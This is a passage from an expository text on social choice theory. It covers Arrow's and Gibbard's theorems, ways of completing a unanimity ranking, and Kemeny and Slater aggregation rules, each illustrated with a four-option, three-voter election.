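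With four or more options, this follows quickly from Gibbard's theorem. Suppose there are two or more oligarchs. One ranks the options a, b, c, d, and the others rank them c, d, a, b. They agree that a is above b and that c is above d, and the group ties every other pair. No scores can produce this relation, because the lead of a over b and the lead of c over d must each exceed the threshold, so their sum exceeds twice the threshold. The lead of a over d and the lead of c over b have the same sum, but neither may exceed the threshold, so there can be only one oligarch.

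### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, first published in 1950, covers groups that want both completeness and full transitivity. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of members, at least two. If a rule turns every possible combination of member orderings into a group ordering, and satisfies weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, then one member is a dictator. That is, the group ranks x above y whenever that member does.

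To prove this, we again take a smallest decisive set and suppose that it has at least two members. One member ranks a above b above c, like voter 1 in the election. The rest of the set rank c above a above b, like voter 3, and anyone outside the set ranks b above c above a, like voter 2. Everyone in the set prefers a to b, so the group ranks a above b. That leaves two possibilities for a and c.

- The group ranks a above c. Only the one member prefers a to c, so by the spreading argument that member alone is decisive.
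- The group ranks c at least as high as a. Since a is above b, transitivity puts c above b. Only the rest of the set prefers c to b, so they are decisive without the one member.

Either way there is a smaller decisive set, which is a contradiction. The smallest decisive set must therefore have one member, who is the dictator.

The proof also shows why its conclusion doesn't apply to the other two rules. Completeness guarantees that one of the two possibilities holds, but the strong Pareto rule leaves a and c unranked, so neither does. The Pareto extension rule ties a and c, but it also ties c and b, which full transitivity would forbid.

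Arrow's theorem, usually read as a result about voting, is also a result about completion. Every completion of the Pareto relation respects unanimous strict preferences. By Arrow's theorem, then, a procedure that settles each pair from the votes on that pair alone can complete the Pareto relation for every combination of ballots only if it follows one person's strict preferences throughout. The Pareto relation always has completions, so the difficulty lies in choosing among them by deciding each pair separately.

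The election makes this concrete. Each of its 31 completions ranks some pair the way only one voter wants:

- If a is at least as high as c, then a is above d, which only voter 1 wants.
- If c is above a, and b is above a, then voter 2 has prevailed over the other two on b and a.
- If c is above a, and a is at least as high as b, then c is above b, which only voter 3 wants.

Suppose the group adopts any one of these completions and commits to settling each pair the same way whenever the votes on it are the same. By the spreading argument, the group has then made one voter a dictator, because treating pairs separately turns the result of one lost vote into a permanent rule.

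Copying the dictator's ranking exactly would not always give a completion. If voter 1 is indifferent between two options and the other two voters prefer the first, a completion must rank the first higher. One procedure that works for all ballots follows voter 1's ranking, uses voter 2's to break ties, and uses voter 3's to break any that remain. It satisfies every condition except anonymity. In the election, it gives the ranking a, b, c, d, which places a above c and d against the wishes of two of the three voters.

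Most procedures in use give up independence by letting the ranking of a and c depend on votes about other options. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard separates two requirements. The first is that a choice should not depend on preferences about unavailable options. The second, which Gibbard calls fixity, is that a single preference relation should determine the group's choices whatever options are available. Arrow's impossibility comes mainly from combining the two, and Gibbard argues that Arrow's own case for independence undermines any rationale for fixity.

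If candidate a withdraws from the election, for example, majorities rank the remaining options b, c, d without a cycle. The group could adopt that order for that menu but decline to put b above c when a is running. Its choices would not depend on absent candidates, as independence requires, but they would not all come from a single ranking. This is a serious objection to treating independence as an obvious requirement on completions. It doesn't help a group that needs one ranking before it knows the menu, because such a group has already accepted fixity.

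### Majorities too large to cycle

Under the Pareto extension rule and the strong Pareto rule, one dissenter among a million members has the same effect as an even split. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, look for rules that can override a few dissenters and still produce a relation that can be completed into a full ranking. They require only Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than transitivity and is both necessary and sufficient for such a completion to exist.

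They keep unrestricted domain, strong Pareto and anonymity, and strengthen independence to neutrality. Neutrality requires the group to judge every pair by the same standard, so if the votes on x and y match the votes on z and w, the results must match too. With m options, the rules that qualify are those that respect unanimity and rank x above y only if the number of people who prefer x is more than (m − 1) times the number who prefer y.

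To see why this threshold prevents cycles, suppose there is a cycle containing a strict preference. Consider the link with the most opponents, or a strict link if none has any opponents, and let l be its number of opponents. This link has more than (m − 1) × l supporters. No person's own ranking contains such a cycle, so each of these supporters must oppose at least one of the other links. But there are at most m − 1 other links, each with at most l opponents, so the chosen link can have at most (m − 1) × l supporters. This is a contradiction, so the cycle cannot exist.

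Bossert and Suzumura give an example with four voters and three options, x, y and z. A 3 to 1 majority may count as a group preference because it has more than twice as many supporters as opponents. Suppose two voters rank x, y, z, the third ranks z, x, y, and the fourth ranks y, z, x. Then x beats y and y beats z, each by 3 to 1, while the voters split evenly on x and z, which stay unranked. The resulting relation is Suzumura-consistent but neither transitive nor quasi-transitive.

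Unanimity would have ranked nothing here and left all 13 possible rankings open. The only completion the 3 to 1 rule allows is x, y, z. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because completing the ranking breaks independence, even though the rule itself decides each pair separately. The vote between x and z is tied 2 to 2, and the completion puts x above z because of how the voters rank each option against y.

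Any lower threshold would allow cycles. Suppose a fourth voter, with the ranking d, a, b, c, joins the four-option election. Now a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a, each by 3 to 1. These majorities just miss the threshold, since with four options the rule requires more than 3 supporters against 1 opponent. Bossert and Suzumura build a similar cycle for every majority that falls short of the threshold.

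This also explains why only the strong Pareto rule remains when there are at least as many options as voters. To overrule even one opponent, x needs at least m supporters, so the group needs at least m + 1 members. In the original election, with three voters and four options, no majority can overrule anyone. Overruling one opponent would take at least five voters, with four of them in support.

Bossert and Suzumura recommend their rules for political elections, which have many voters and few candidates. If no ballot contains a tie, the winning side needs more than two thirds of the votes when there are three candidates, more than three quarters when there are four, and more than 90% when there are ten. The three-candidate threshold is far below unanimity, but the difference shrinks with each candidate added. A close vote between two candidates leaves them unranked relative to each other,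 however many people vote.

The axioms also allow some strange rules. With seven voters and three options, a rule can rank x above y when the vote is 5 to 2 but leave them unranked when it is 6 to 1. The axioms don't require extra support to help an option, so a group would probably want to add that condition.

To improve on unanimity, a rule must also allow relations like the one in the four-voter case, where x is above y and y is above z but x and z are unranked. In *Quasi-transitive and Suzumura consistent relations* (2011), the same two economists require quasi-transitivity as well as Suzumura consistency and keep their other axioms unchanged. Only the strong Pareto rule satisfies all of these requirements.

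Duddy and Piggins respond to the lone dissenter differently, by letting group preferences come in degrees. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which the group prefers x to y is roughly the share of members who do. In the election, the group prefers c to d to degree 1, and a to b to degree ⅔. A single opponent lowers the degree but cannot reduce it to zero, so each member has only a weak veto.

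Whether this avoids Gibbard's conclusion depends on what transitivity means for degrees. If two thirds of the members prefer a to b and two thirds prefer b to c, at least one third must hold both preferences and so prefer a to c. If only half hold each preference, the two halves need not overlap, and nothing follows about a and c. Duddy and Piggins prove that weak vetoes are possible when two positive degrees can combine to zero in this way. If two positive degrees always combine to a positive one, the oligarchs again have a full veto.

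The proportional rule gives more detail about disagreement than a gap does, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. In the election, the group prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each to degree ⅔. Anyone who needs a ranking still has to decide which of these preferences to set aside.

### When members leave gaps too

So far every member has had a complete ranking, but people often can't compare two very different options. Endriss and Grandi (2016) show in *Graph Aggregation* that allowing gaps in the ballots does little to weaken the impossibility results, even though gaps might leave less to disagree about. They let both the members and the group have any quasi-ordering. Under their independence axiom, which is stricter than Arrow's, whether the group puts x at least as high as y may depend only on which members do so, not on who also puts y at least as high as x. The group must adopt every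 weak preference that all members share, and none that no member holds. With three or more options, the rules that satisfy these conditions are exactly the oligarchies, in which the group keeps only the weak preferences that all the oligarchs share.

If the group requires slightly more than this, the oligarchy shrinks to one person. Suppose the group must have an option that is at least as good as all the others, or one that is at least as bad as all the others. Two oligarchs with opposite rankings share no preferences, so their group would have neither. Only a dictatorship can guarantee such an option, even if each member's own preferences always include one. Endriss and Grandi note that a still weaker requirement, that the group rank at least one pair of options, also leads to dictatorship. If one oligarch compares only a with b and another compares only c with d, they share no comparisons,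 so the group ranks nothing.

Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman reached a similar result in 1991 while studying how a reasoner could merge conflicting rules of thumb. They required the group to rank, in either direction, every pair that at least one member ranks. This still implies a dictator, even though, unlike completeness, it allows gaps wherever no member has a view. If two oligarchs disagreed about a pair, the group would leave it unranked, which the requirement forbids.

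The demand for an agreed best or worst option goes back to *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, by Pini, Rossi and colleagues. They use the ordinary independence axiom and prove a weaker conclusion. If the group's top options always tie with one another, or its bottom options always do, then at least one member is a "weak dictator". When this member prefers x to y, the group either agrees or leaves the pair unranked. A weak dictator need not have special power, since every member is one under the strong Pareto rule. The theorem excludes only rules under which every member is sometimes overruled. It also applies to any group that wants a complete ranking, since the top options of a complete ranking always tie.

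Pini and colleagues also look for ballots on which majority voting works. In their version, x beats y only if more members prefer x than either prefer y or cannot compare the two. They start from a condition that Sen found for complete strict rankings: among any three options, there must be one that no member ranks first, one that no member ranks second, or one that no member ranks third. If every way of completing the members' rankings satisfies this condition, the majority relation is transitive.

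Suppose voter 3 in the election puts c first and cannot compare a, b and d. One way of filling in this ballot restores the original election, with its cycle through a, b and c, so the condition fails. Majorities put b above c, c above both a and d, and b above d, but they leave a and b unranked because only voter 1 prefers a to b. The relation is not transitive, but it no longer contains a cycle, and each of its completions puts b first and c second.

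With a full ballot, voter 3 would have ranked a above b and preserved the cycle. Leaving out that comparison breaks the cycle and puts b first, although voter 3's first choice is c. This may be fair if voter 3 truly cannot compare a with b, but if voter 3 merely stopped after writing the first name, the rule wrongly treats a missing answer as a vote against a.

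## Filling the gaps in a unanimity ranking

Arrow's theorem applies to groups that settle each pair of options separately. A group can avoid it by considering its Pareto relation as a whole, and several procedures do this without consulting the ballots again. Each procedure can complete any quasi-ordering of finitely many options, but their completions sometimes differ.

### Layering

Layering ties all the maximal options for first place and removes them. It then ties the maximal options among the rest for second place, and continues until every option is ranked. Nishimura and Ok call the result the canonical completion. In the four-option election, no option is unanimously better than a, b or c, so these three tie for first and d comes last.

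Starting from the top ranks each option as high as the options above it allow, so a and b, which the voters have not agreed to place anywhere, go at the top. We can also start from the bottom, tying all the options that are not better than any other, removing them and repeating. In this election, that gives an equally valid completion with c first and a, b and d tied below it.

Layering also makes the ranking of two options depend on the other options. Suppose a new option e joins the election, and all voters prefer it to a but disagree about how it compares with b, c and d. Then e, b and c form the top layer, and a drops to the second, where it ties with d, even though no voter has changed their mind about a and d.

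### Average position

Another procedure lists all the strict rankings that extend the relation, called its linear extensions, and orders the options by their average position in them. If the relation contains ties, we first merge the tied options. An option that is better than another in the relation comes before it in every linear extension, so it also has the better average. Montes and colleagues include this method among the notable ways of choosing a full ranking to represent a partial one, a problem that also comes up in chemistry.

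The Pareto relation in the election has 12 linear extensions, the strict rankings with c above d.

| Option | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5/3 |
| a | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5/2 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5/2 |
| d | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10/3 |

Now c is first, a and b tie for second, and d is last. The method treats the top and bottom alike, but it depends on giving all 12 rankings equal weight. It also puts c above a and b only because everyone thinks d is worse than c.

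This makes the method easy to manipulate. Suppose a is better than e, c is better than d, and all other pairs are unranked. Then a and c have the same average position. If someone nominates a fifth option that is worse than a and unranked against the rest, a's average becomes 1.5 and c's becomes 2, so a wins. An option's supporters could therefore help it by nominating inferior copies of it. Under layering, a and c would stay tied.

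We could instead rank x above y when x is higher in more than half of the linear extensions. In the election this gives the same result as averaging, but in general it can produce cycles, which averaging cannot do because it orders the options by a number. Chan and Pak (2023), in *Linear extensions of finite posets*, recount that Peter Fishburn found a transitive relation on 31 options for which this happens, and that the smallest such relation has nine options. Condorcet's paradox can therefore recur even if we replace the voters with all the strict rankings that respect their unanimous preferences.

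### How hard it is to find the averages

In *Completions for Space of Preferences*, Rozen counts linear extensions by removing one option at a time. The first option in a ranking must have nothing above it in the relation, so the total is the sum, over all such options, of the number of ways to rank the rest. If the relation splits into parts with no comparisons between them, we can also divide the factorial of the number of options by the factorial of each part's size, then multiply by the number of extensions of each part. The election has three parts (a, b, and the pair c and d), each with one extension, so the count is 4!/(1! × 1! × 2!) = 12.

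Rozen warns that the step-by-step method becomes very hard with a few tens of options. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting linear extensions is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. They showed that finding average positions is similarly hard. In *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets* (2020), Dittmer and Pak proved that counting remains #P-complete even when the relation contains no chain of three options, each better than the next. Counting is also #P-complete for relations formed by the agreements between two strict rankings, such as the Pareto relation of a two-person committee.

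In practice a group can estimate the averages by sampling. The simplest method Chan and Pak describe starts with any linear extension, picks two neighbouring options at random, swaps them if the relation allows it, and repeats. The number of steps needed to approximate a random draw grows only slightly faster than the cube of the number of options.

*Estimation of Averaged Ranks by a Local Partial Order Model* also gives a quick formula for estimating an option's average position. If an option is better than S of the N options and unranked against U of them, its estimated position, counting from the bottom, is (S + 1)(N + 1)/(N + 1 − U). For c this gives 2 × 5/3 = 10/3 from the bottom, or 5/3 from the top, which is exact. The formula isn't always exact. If w is better than y, x is better than both y and z, and the other pairs are unranked, w's average position from the bottom is 3.2, but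 the formula gives 3.33.

### The closest complete ranking

One way to decide between these completions is to choose the one closest to the original relation. The standard measure of distance counts the ordered pairs that belong to exactly one of the two relations. For strict rankings, this is twice the number of pairs they order differently, which is also the basis of the Kemeny distance.

Nishimura and Ok point out that counting pairs does not help in filling gaps. Filling the gap between a and b with a strict ranking adds one ordered pair, whichever is ranked higher. The Pareto relation in the election has five gaps, so all 12 of its linear extensions are at distance 5 from it, and no complete ranking is closer. A tie adds two pairs, so it increases the distance more than a strict ranking does.

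Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, propose measuring the distance between two preference relations by the choices they lead to. For each menu (a non-empty set of available options), we count the options that are maximal under only one of the two relations. The sum over all menus is the top-difference distance. In a strict ranking of five options, swapping the top two changes the choice in all eight menus that contain both, so the distance is 16. Swapping the bottom two changes the choice only when nothing else is available, so the distance is 2, whereas counting the pairs ranked differently would treat the two swaps as equally large.

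A best complete approximation is a complete, transitive relation with the smallest top-difference distance from the original. Nishimura and Ok prove that it is always a completion of the original, although the definition doesn't require this. They also prove that it is a maximal completion, which means that no other completion contains it. Adding any further tie would erase one of the original strict preferences.

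The election shows why the proof is not trivial. If we tie all four options, we lose the preference for c over d, yet the distance from the Pareto relation is only 4. The mistakes are in the four menus that contain both c and d, where d should not be chosen. Moving d below the other three corrects these mistakes but creates three new ones, because d is no longer chosen from {a, d}, {b, d} and {a, b, d}. The distance falls to 3. The general proof also moves an option down. It pairs each menu where the fit gets worse with one where it improves, formed by adding the option that should have ranked higher.

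Since the best approximation is a completion, we can find it by counting. A completion keeps every strict preference, so any option it puts at the top of a menu is also maximal there in the original relation. A completion can therefore drop maximal options but cannot add any. Its distance from the original is the number of maximal options in the original minus the number of top options in the completion, both summed over all menus.

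In the election, each of the four options belongs to 8 menus, for a total of 32. The Pareto relation excludes d from the choices in the four menus that contain both c and d, so its total is 28. For a complete ranking, suppose that k options, including x itself, rank no higher than x. Then x is at the top of a menu exactly when the menu consists of x and any number of the other k − 1 options, which is true of 2^(k − 1) menus. Under layering, a, b and c each have k = 4 and are each chosen from 8 menus, while d has k = 1 and is chosen from one. The total is 25, so the distance is 28 − 25 = 3.

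| Ranking | Total choices | Distance from the Pareto relation |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c tied, then d (layering) | 25 | 3 |
| a, c tied, then b, d tied | 20 | 8 |
| b, c tied, then a, d tied | 20 | 8 |
| c, then a, b, d tied (layering from the bottom) | 20 | 8 |
| c, then a, b tied, then d (average position) | 17 | 11 |
| any of the 12 linear extensions | 15 | 13 |

The first four rows are the maximal completions, and layering is the closest. Nishimura and Ok state the result using an index that sums 2^k over the options instead of 2^(k − 1). The index (50 for layering) is therefore twice the total number of choices, and the same rankings maximise both. They prove in their index theorem that the best complete approximations are the completions with the largest index.

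### When layering is the best approximation

Layering does not always give the best approximation. Suppose a committee is choosing a site for a library. Everyone prefers site A to sites B, C and D, but the members disagree about how to order those three and about how a fifth site, E, compares with each of the others. Layering ties A with E above the rest. The only other maximal completion puts A alone at the top and ties E with B, C and D. Layering gives 44 choices over all the menus and the other ranking gives 48, because tying E with three sites allows more choices than tying it with one. The best approximation therefore puts E at the bottom. With only two sites below A, the two rankings would be equally close.

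Nishimura and Ok give a sufficient condition for layering to be the only best approximation. For any selection of some but not all of the options in a layer, the dependent options are those that are worse than at least one selected option but not worse than any unselected option in that layer. The condition is that, for every such selection, the index of the relation among the dependent options is less than 2^(s + t), where s is the number of selected options and t is the number of dependent options.

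It is enough for t to be less than 2^s. The election meets this test because c has one dependent, d, and 1 is less than 2. The library example doesn't, because A has three dependents. It also fails the full condition, since their index is 24 and the limit is 16. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Several well-known relations satisfy it:

- If we rank one set above another when it contains everything in the other and more, the best approximation ranks sets by their number of elements.
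- If we order the ways of dividing a set into cells by how fine they are, the best approximation counts the cells.
- If each option gives each of two people a utility level from 1 to m, and every combination of levels is available, the best approximation of the Pareto relation adds the two levels.

Nishimura and Ok don't present the first result as an argument for counting elements in practice. If each set contains one person's rights, counting would give the same rank to someone whose only right is to vote and someone whose only right is to keep a dog.

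They compare the third result to utilitarianism, but the sum comes from the shape of the grid rather than from information about welfare. The best approximation counts steps up each person's scale, regardless of how much welfare each step represents. If one person's levels 1, 2 and 3 represented 1, 2 and 10 units of welfare instead of 1, 2 and 3, the Pareto relation would be the same, and so would the best approximation.

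For other relations, the best approximation may be hard to find and may not be unique. For any number k, some relation has exactly k best approximations. Nishimura and Ok leave open how to compute best approximations in general and what they look like for semiorders.

### Is closeness the right aim?

The top-difference distance treats a gap like a tie, because two options are both maximal whether they are tied or unranked. A relation that ranks nothing is therefore at distance zero from one that ties everything. This may be reasonable for an economist who wants to predict what an indecisive person will choose. But slightly improving one of two options breaks a tie between them, whereas it may leave them unranked if they were unranked before, and the distance doesn't reflect this difference.

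Closeness also conflicts with one purpose of a completion, narrowing the group's choices, because the closest completion is by definition the one that narrows them least. In the election, layering narrows the choice in only three of the 15 menus, and when all four options are available, the group must still choose among a, b and c. Average position picks c, but that method's distance is 11 because it narrows the choice in so many menus.

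The measure also gives every menu equal weight, as if each option independently had a 50% chance of being available. In elections, all the candidates usually stay in the race. If each library site is instead available with the same probability above two thirds, independently of the others, layering gives the better fit, and E moves from the bottom to a tie for first. The committee would therefore have to settle how often sites fall through before it could say which ranking is closest, even though this has nothing to do with how good the sites are.

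*On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (Aveni, Crippa and Principi, 2024) studies a family of distances between strict rankings that weights menus by their size and options by their importance. If only two-option menus count and all options are equally important, the result is the Kendall distance, which counts the pairs that the rankings order differently. We can apply the same weights to the Pareto relation in the election. If only two-option menus count, tying all four options gives a distance of 1 from the Pareto relation, and layering gives 2. The closest complete relation then loses the unanimous preference for c over d, so it is not a completion. Whether the best approximation is guaranteed to respect unanimity therefore depends on how we weight the menus.

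A more basic objection applies to all three methods, including layering and average position. Like any procedure that uses only the Pareto relation, they ignore how many people are on each side of a disagreement. In the election, they therefore rank a above d, although a majority prefers d.

Suppose the library committee has 100 members, of whom 99 think E is the best site and one thinks it is the worst. That one member's disagreement leaves E unranked, so the Pareto relation is the one described above. Layering ties E with A, average position puts E second, and the best complete approximation ties it for last. None of the three methods makes E the outright winner, and all three would rank it the same if 99 members thought it was the worst site and one thought it was the best.

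## Choosing the ranking that overrides the fewest votes

A group that wants its ranking to reflect how many members are on each side can start from its majority relation instead of its Pareto relation. If the majorities form a cycle, the group has to decide which ones to overrule.

### Tying the options in a cycle

The crudest repair is to take the transitive closure of the majority relation, which ranks one option at least as high as another if a chain of majority wins or ties leads from the first to the second. Majority voting compares every pair, so the closure always ranks all the options, with those on the same cycle tied. The options in first place form the top cycle, the smallest set whose members all beat every option outside it.

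In the four-option election, one cycle runs through all four options, so the closure ties them all. It keeps every weak preference in the majority relation but loses all six strict ones, including the unanimous preference for c over d. The top cycle is also a poor guide to choice, since it contains d. The closure does less harm when a cycle involves only a few minor options, because it ties those options and leaves the others in the order the majorities gave them.

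### Slater's rule and Kemeny's rule

We can resolve a cycle by overruling as few majority results or votes as possible, instead of giving up every strict preference in it. Patrick Slater's rule, from 1961, picks the strict ranking that contradicts the fewest majority results. John Kemeny's rule, from 1959, picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with voters, counting one each time a voter orders a pair the other way.

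Let N(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y, and let M(x, y) = N(x, y) − N(y, x) be the majority margin. For a strict ranking R:

- Slater's count is the number of pairs with x above y in R and M(y, x) > 0.
- Kemeny's count is the sum of N(y, x) over all pairs with x above y in R.

On every pair, R must disagree with at least the smaller side, so some disagreement is unavoidable. Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that Kemeny's count is this unavoidable total plus the margins of the majorities that R overrules. Kemeny's rule therefore minimises the sum of these margins, while Slater's rule minimises the number of overruled majorities.

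In the election, a's win over b is the only result that is part of every cycle. If we overrule it alone, the remaining results give the ranking b, c, d, a. Every other strict ranking overrules at least two majorities. Five of the six pairs have one dissenter each, so every strict ranking overrides at least 5 votes. Overruling a's win over b adds one vote to this total, and overruling two or more majorities adds at least two, so b, c, d, a has a Kemeny count of 6 and every other strict ranking has at least 7.

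| Ranking | Majorities overruled | Disagreements with voters 1, 2 and 3 | Kemeny's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, d, a | a over b | 3, 0, 3 | 6 |
| a, b, c, d | c over a, d over a | 0, 3, 4 | 7 |
| c, d, a, b | b over c, b over d | 4, 3, 0 | 7 |
| b, c, a, d | a over b, d over a | 2, 1, 4 | 7 |
| c, a, b, d | b over c, d over a | 2, 3, 2 | 7 |
| c, b, d, a | b over c, a over b | 4, 1, 2 | 7 |

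The two rules can give different results when margins vary. Suppose two more voters join, with the rankings a, b, c, d and d, c, a, b. They agree only that a is better than b, so that margin rises from 1 to 3 and the others stay the same. Slater's rule still returns b, c, d, a, which now overrules a 4 to 1 majority. Kemeny's rule instead overrules two 3 to 2 majorities. It returns three rankings (a, b, c, d; c, a, b, d; and c, d, a, b), all with a above b.

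With only two voters, Kemeny's rule adds nothing to the Pareto relation. If the voters disagree about a pair, either order overrides one vote, so any ranking that respects their agreements is optimal. Suppose we allow ties and count a tie as half a disagreement with each voter who ranks the pair. For the two-person committee with the rankings a, b, c, d and c, d, b, a, the optimal rankings are then exactly the 31 completions of the Pareto relation. The four-option election has the same Pareto relation, but with its three ballots, Kemeny's rule selects just one of the 31.

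### Why both rules respect unanimity

Suppose every voter prefers x to y, but a ranking puts y above x. Then swapping x and y always improves the ranking. The swap changes only the order of x and y and how each compares with the options between them. Let z be one of those options. The ranking has y above z above x before the swap and x above z above y after it.

Under Kemeny's rule, a voter who ranks x, z, y in that order disagreed with both comparisons involving z and now agrees with both. A voter who puts z above or below both x and y disagreed with one of those comparisons before and disagrees with one now. The total number of disagreements over comparisons involving z therefore cannot rise, and the total over x and y falls by one for each voter.

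For Slater's rule, the swap cannot increase the number of overruled majorities involving z. Anyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, so x does at least as well against z as y does. If the new ranking overrules a majority for z over x, there is also a majority for z over y, which the old ranking overruled. Likewise, if the new ranking overrules a majority for y over z, the old one overruled a majority for x over z. The new ranking also no longer overrules the unanimous preference for x over y.

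This argument requires each voter's preferences to be transitive. If they are also strict, every ranking that either rule returns is a completion of the Pareto relation. By Arrow's theorem, any non-dictatorial rule that completes the Pareto relation for all ballots violates independence, so both of these rules violate it.

Kemeny's rule also protects majorities that fall slightly short of unanimity. Phung and Hamel (2023), in *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes*, state that with m options, x is above y in every Kemeny ranking if more than a share 1 − 1/m of the voters prefer x to y. To prove this, suppose that a Kemeny ranking puts y above x with k options between them, and let q of the n voters prefer y to x. We could move x up to just above y, or move y down to just below x. Add together the effects of these two moves on Kemeny's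 count:

- The pair x, y lowers the sum by 2(n − 2q).
- A voter who prefers x to y must prefer x to z or z to y, so this voter cannot raise the sum through any z in between.
- Each of the q other voters can raise it by at most 2 for each z.

The sum is therefore negative if n is greater than (k + 2)q. Since k + 2 is at most m, this is true whenever q is less than n/m, and then at least one of the moves improves the ranking. (Phung and Hamel's own proof swaps x and y and loses a factor of 2 in one step. The swap gives a weaker bound, but their result is correct.)

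This is the same threshold that Bossert and Suzumura found for majorities too large to form a cycle. So when ballots are strict, every Kemeny ranking keeps all the strict preferences that their rules can produce. With four options the threshold is three quarters, so the 2 to 1 majority for a over b is too small to guarantee that every Kemeny ranking puts a above b.

### Which majorities always survive

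Both rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which requires an option that beats every other in pairwise votes to come first. If it were ranked lower, moving it to the top would reduce the count. They also satisfy Michel Truchon's extended Condorcet criterion, which requires a whole group of options to come first if every option in it beats every option outside it. Their rankings therefore keep the order of the transitive closure and only break its ties.

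In 2022, Ando, Sukegawa and Takagi introduced a still stronger criterion, under which every optimal ranking keeps any majority preference that is not part of a cycle of strict majorities. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (Kawashima and Sukegawa, 2026) illustrates the difference with an election in which b beats c, but both tie with d. The ties put b, c and d in a single class of the transitive closure, so the extended criterion does not settle their order. But no chain of strict majorities leads from c back to b, so b must be above c in every optimal ranking.

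To see why, suppose we sort the options into classes, putting two options in the same class if chains of strict majorities lead from each to the other. We then define a relation that keeps an optimal ranking's order within each class and follows the majorities between classes. No cycle can run through two classes, so this relation has a completion. The completion overrules no majority that the optimal ranking respected, and it restores any majority preference between classes that the optimal ranking overruled. If there were any to restore, the completion would override fewer votes than the optimal ranking, which is impossible. In the four-option election, every majority preference is on some cycle, so only the result about near-unanimity settles a pair in advance.

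### When ballots contain ties

Kawashima and Sukegawa extend these results to a version of Kemeny's rule that allows ties both on the ballots and in the result. The distance between two rankings is 2 for each pair they order oppositely plus 1 for each pair tied in only one of them. Ranking x above y then gives a smaller total distance from the ballots than tying them only if the margin for x is larger than the number of voters who tie the pair.

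By their first theorem, every optimal ranking keeps a preference that passes this test unless a chain of such preferences, or of pairs for which a tie is at least as good as either order, leads from the less preferred option back to the preferred one. Their second theorem applies to a set of options that such chains connect in both directions. If a tie is at least as good as either strict order for every pair in the set, some optimal ranking ties the whole set. Every optimal ranking ties any pair for which a tie is strictly better.

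This can prevent the rule from completing the Pareto relation. Suppose two of five voters prefer x to y and the other three are indifferent. Nobody prefers y, so the Pareto relation puts x strictly above y. Ranking x above y adds 3 to the total distance, one for each indifferent voter, but a tie adds only 2. The rule therefore ties x and y, and the result is not a completion. If all five voters preferred x to y, the rule would still rank x above y, because a similar argument about moving options works when ballots contain ties. To keep x above y even when some voters are indifferent, a group could minimise the distance over completions of the Pareto relation only.

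The theorems rest on a condition that Kawashima and Sukegawa call "unicycle-free". They represent a relation by arrows, with arrows in both directions for a tie, and define a unicycle as a cycle of arrows whose reverse is not also in the relation. At least one arrow in such a cycle has no arrow opposite it, so it is a strict preference. A unicycle is therefore a cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one, and a relation is unicycle-free exactly when it is Suzumura-consistent. (They require the options in a cycle to be distinct, but this makes no difference, since we can always shorten a cycle around its strict preference until no option repeats.)

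Their "parsimonious extension" is a completion, so their result that a relation has one if and only if it is unicycle-free is Suzumura's 1976 theorem for finitely many options. They give their own proof and do not cite Suzumura. The theorem helps explain Kemeny's rule, which makes the majority relation Suzumura-consistent by overriding as few votes as possible and then completes the result.

### Young and Levenglick's theorem

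Many rules respect unanimity and avoid cycles, so these properties alone don't justify choosing Kemeny's rule. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies three axioms. The rule may return several rankings if they tie for best.

- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all options alike.
- **Consistency:** if two separate groups have some chosen rankings in common, the merged group chooses exactly those rankings.
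- **The Condorcet property:** if a majority prefers x to y, no chosen ranking puts y immediately above x. If the vote is tied, swapping x and y when they are neighbours gives another chosen ranking.

The first half of the Condorcet property is easy to defend, because swapping two neighbours changes no other comparison, but it doesn't guarantee much by itself. In the election, every neighbouring pair in the ranking d, a, b, c follows the majority, yet d comes first even though everyone prefers c to d.

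The second half is more controversial. If one voter ranks x, y, z and another ranks y, z, x, then x ties with both other options. The property requires that if y, z, x is a chosen ranking, then y, x, z and x, y, z are too, so x is as suitable for first place as for last. Young and Levenglick reason that an option that ties with every other is no better or worse than any of them. Someone who cares about ballot positions could reply that x belongs in the middle, since its average position is second.

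This disagreement matters because the proof depends mostly on how such options are treated. If we keep neutrality and consistency, and require only that an option that ties with all the others can swap places with any neighbour, three rules remain: Kemeny's rule, the same rule with its rankings reversed, and the rule that always returns every ranking.

Kemeny's rule satisfies consistency, but Slater's does not. Kemeny's counts for two groups add up, so a ranking that is best for both is best for the merged group. Suppose two voters rank x, y, z, two rank z, x, y, and one ranks y, z, x. The majorities form a cycle, and Slater's rule returns all three of these rankings. If a sixth voter ranks y, z, x, consistency requires the group to choose that ranking alone, but the cycle remains and Slater's rule still returns all three. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties*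 (2015) derives failures of this kind directly from Young and Levenglick's theorem.

But consistency in rankings does not imply consistency in winners. Suppose one committee has six members, two with each ballot from the four-option election, so Kemeny's rule again gives b, c, d, a. A second committee has three members, two ranking b, a, c, d and one ranking a, b, c, d, so the rule gives b, a, c, d. Both committees put b first. When they merge, a beats each of the other options by 5 to 4, so Kemeny's rule puts a first. This does not violate the axiom, because the two committees chose different rankings.

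Young and Levenglick show that no rule can avoid such cases if it always elects an option that beats all others. Their theorem is therefore a better argument for choosing the ranking that overrides the fewest votes when a group needs the whole ranking than when it only needs a winner.

### Kemeny's ranking as an estimate

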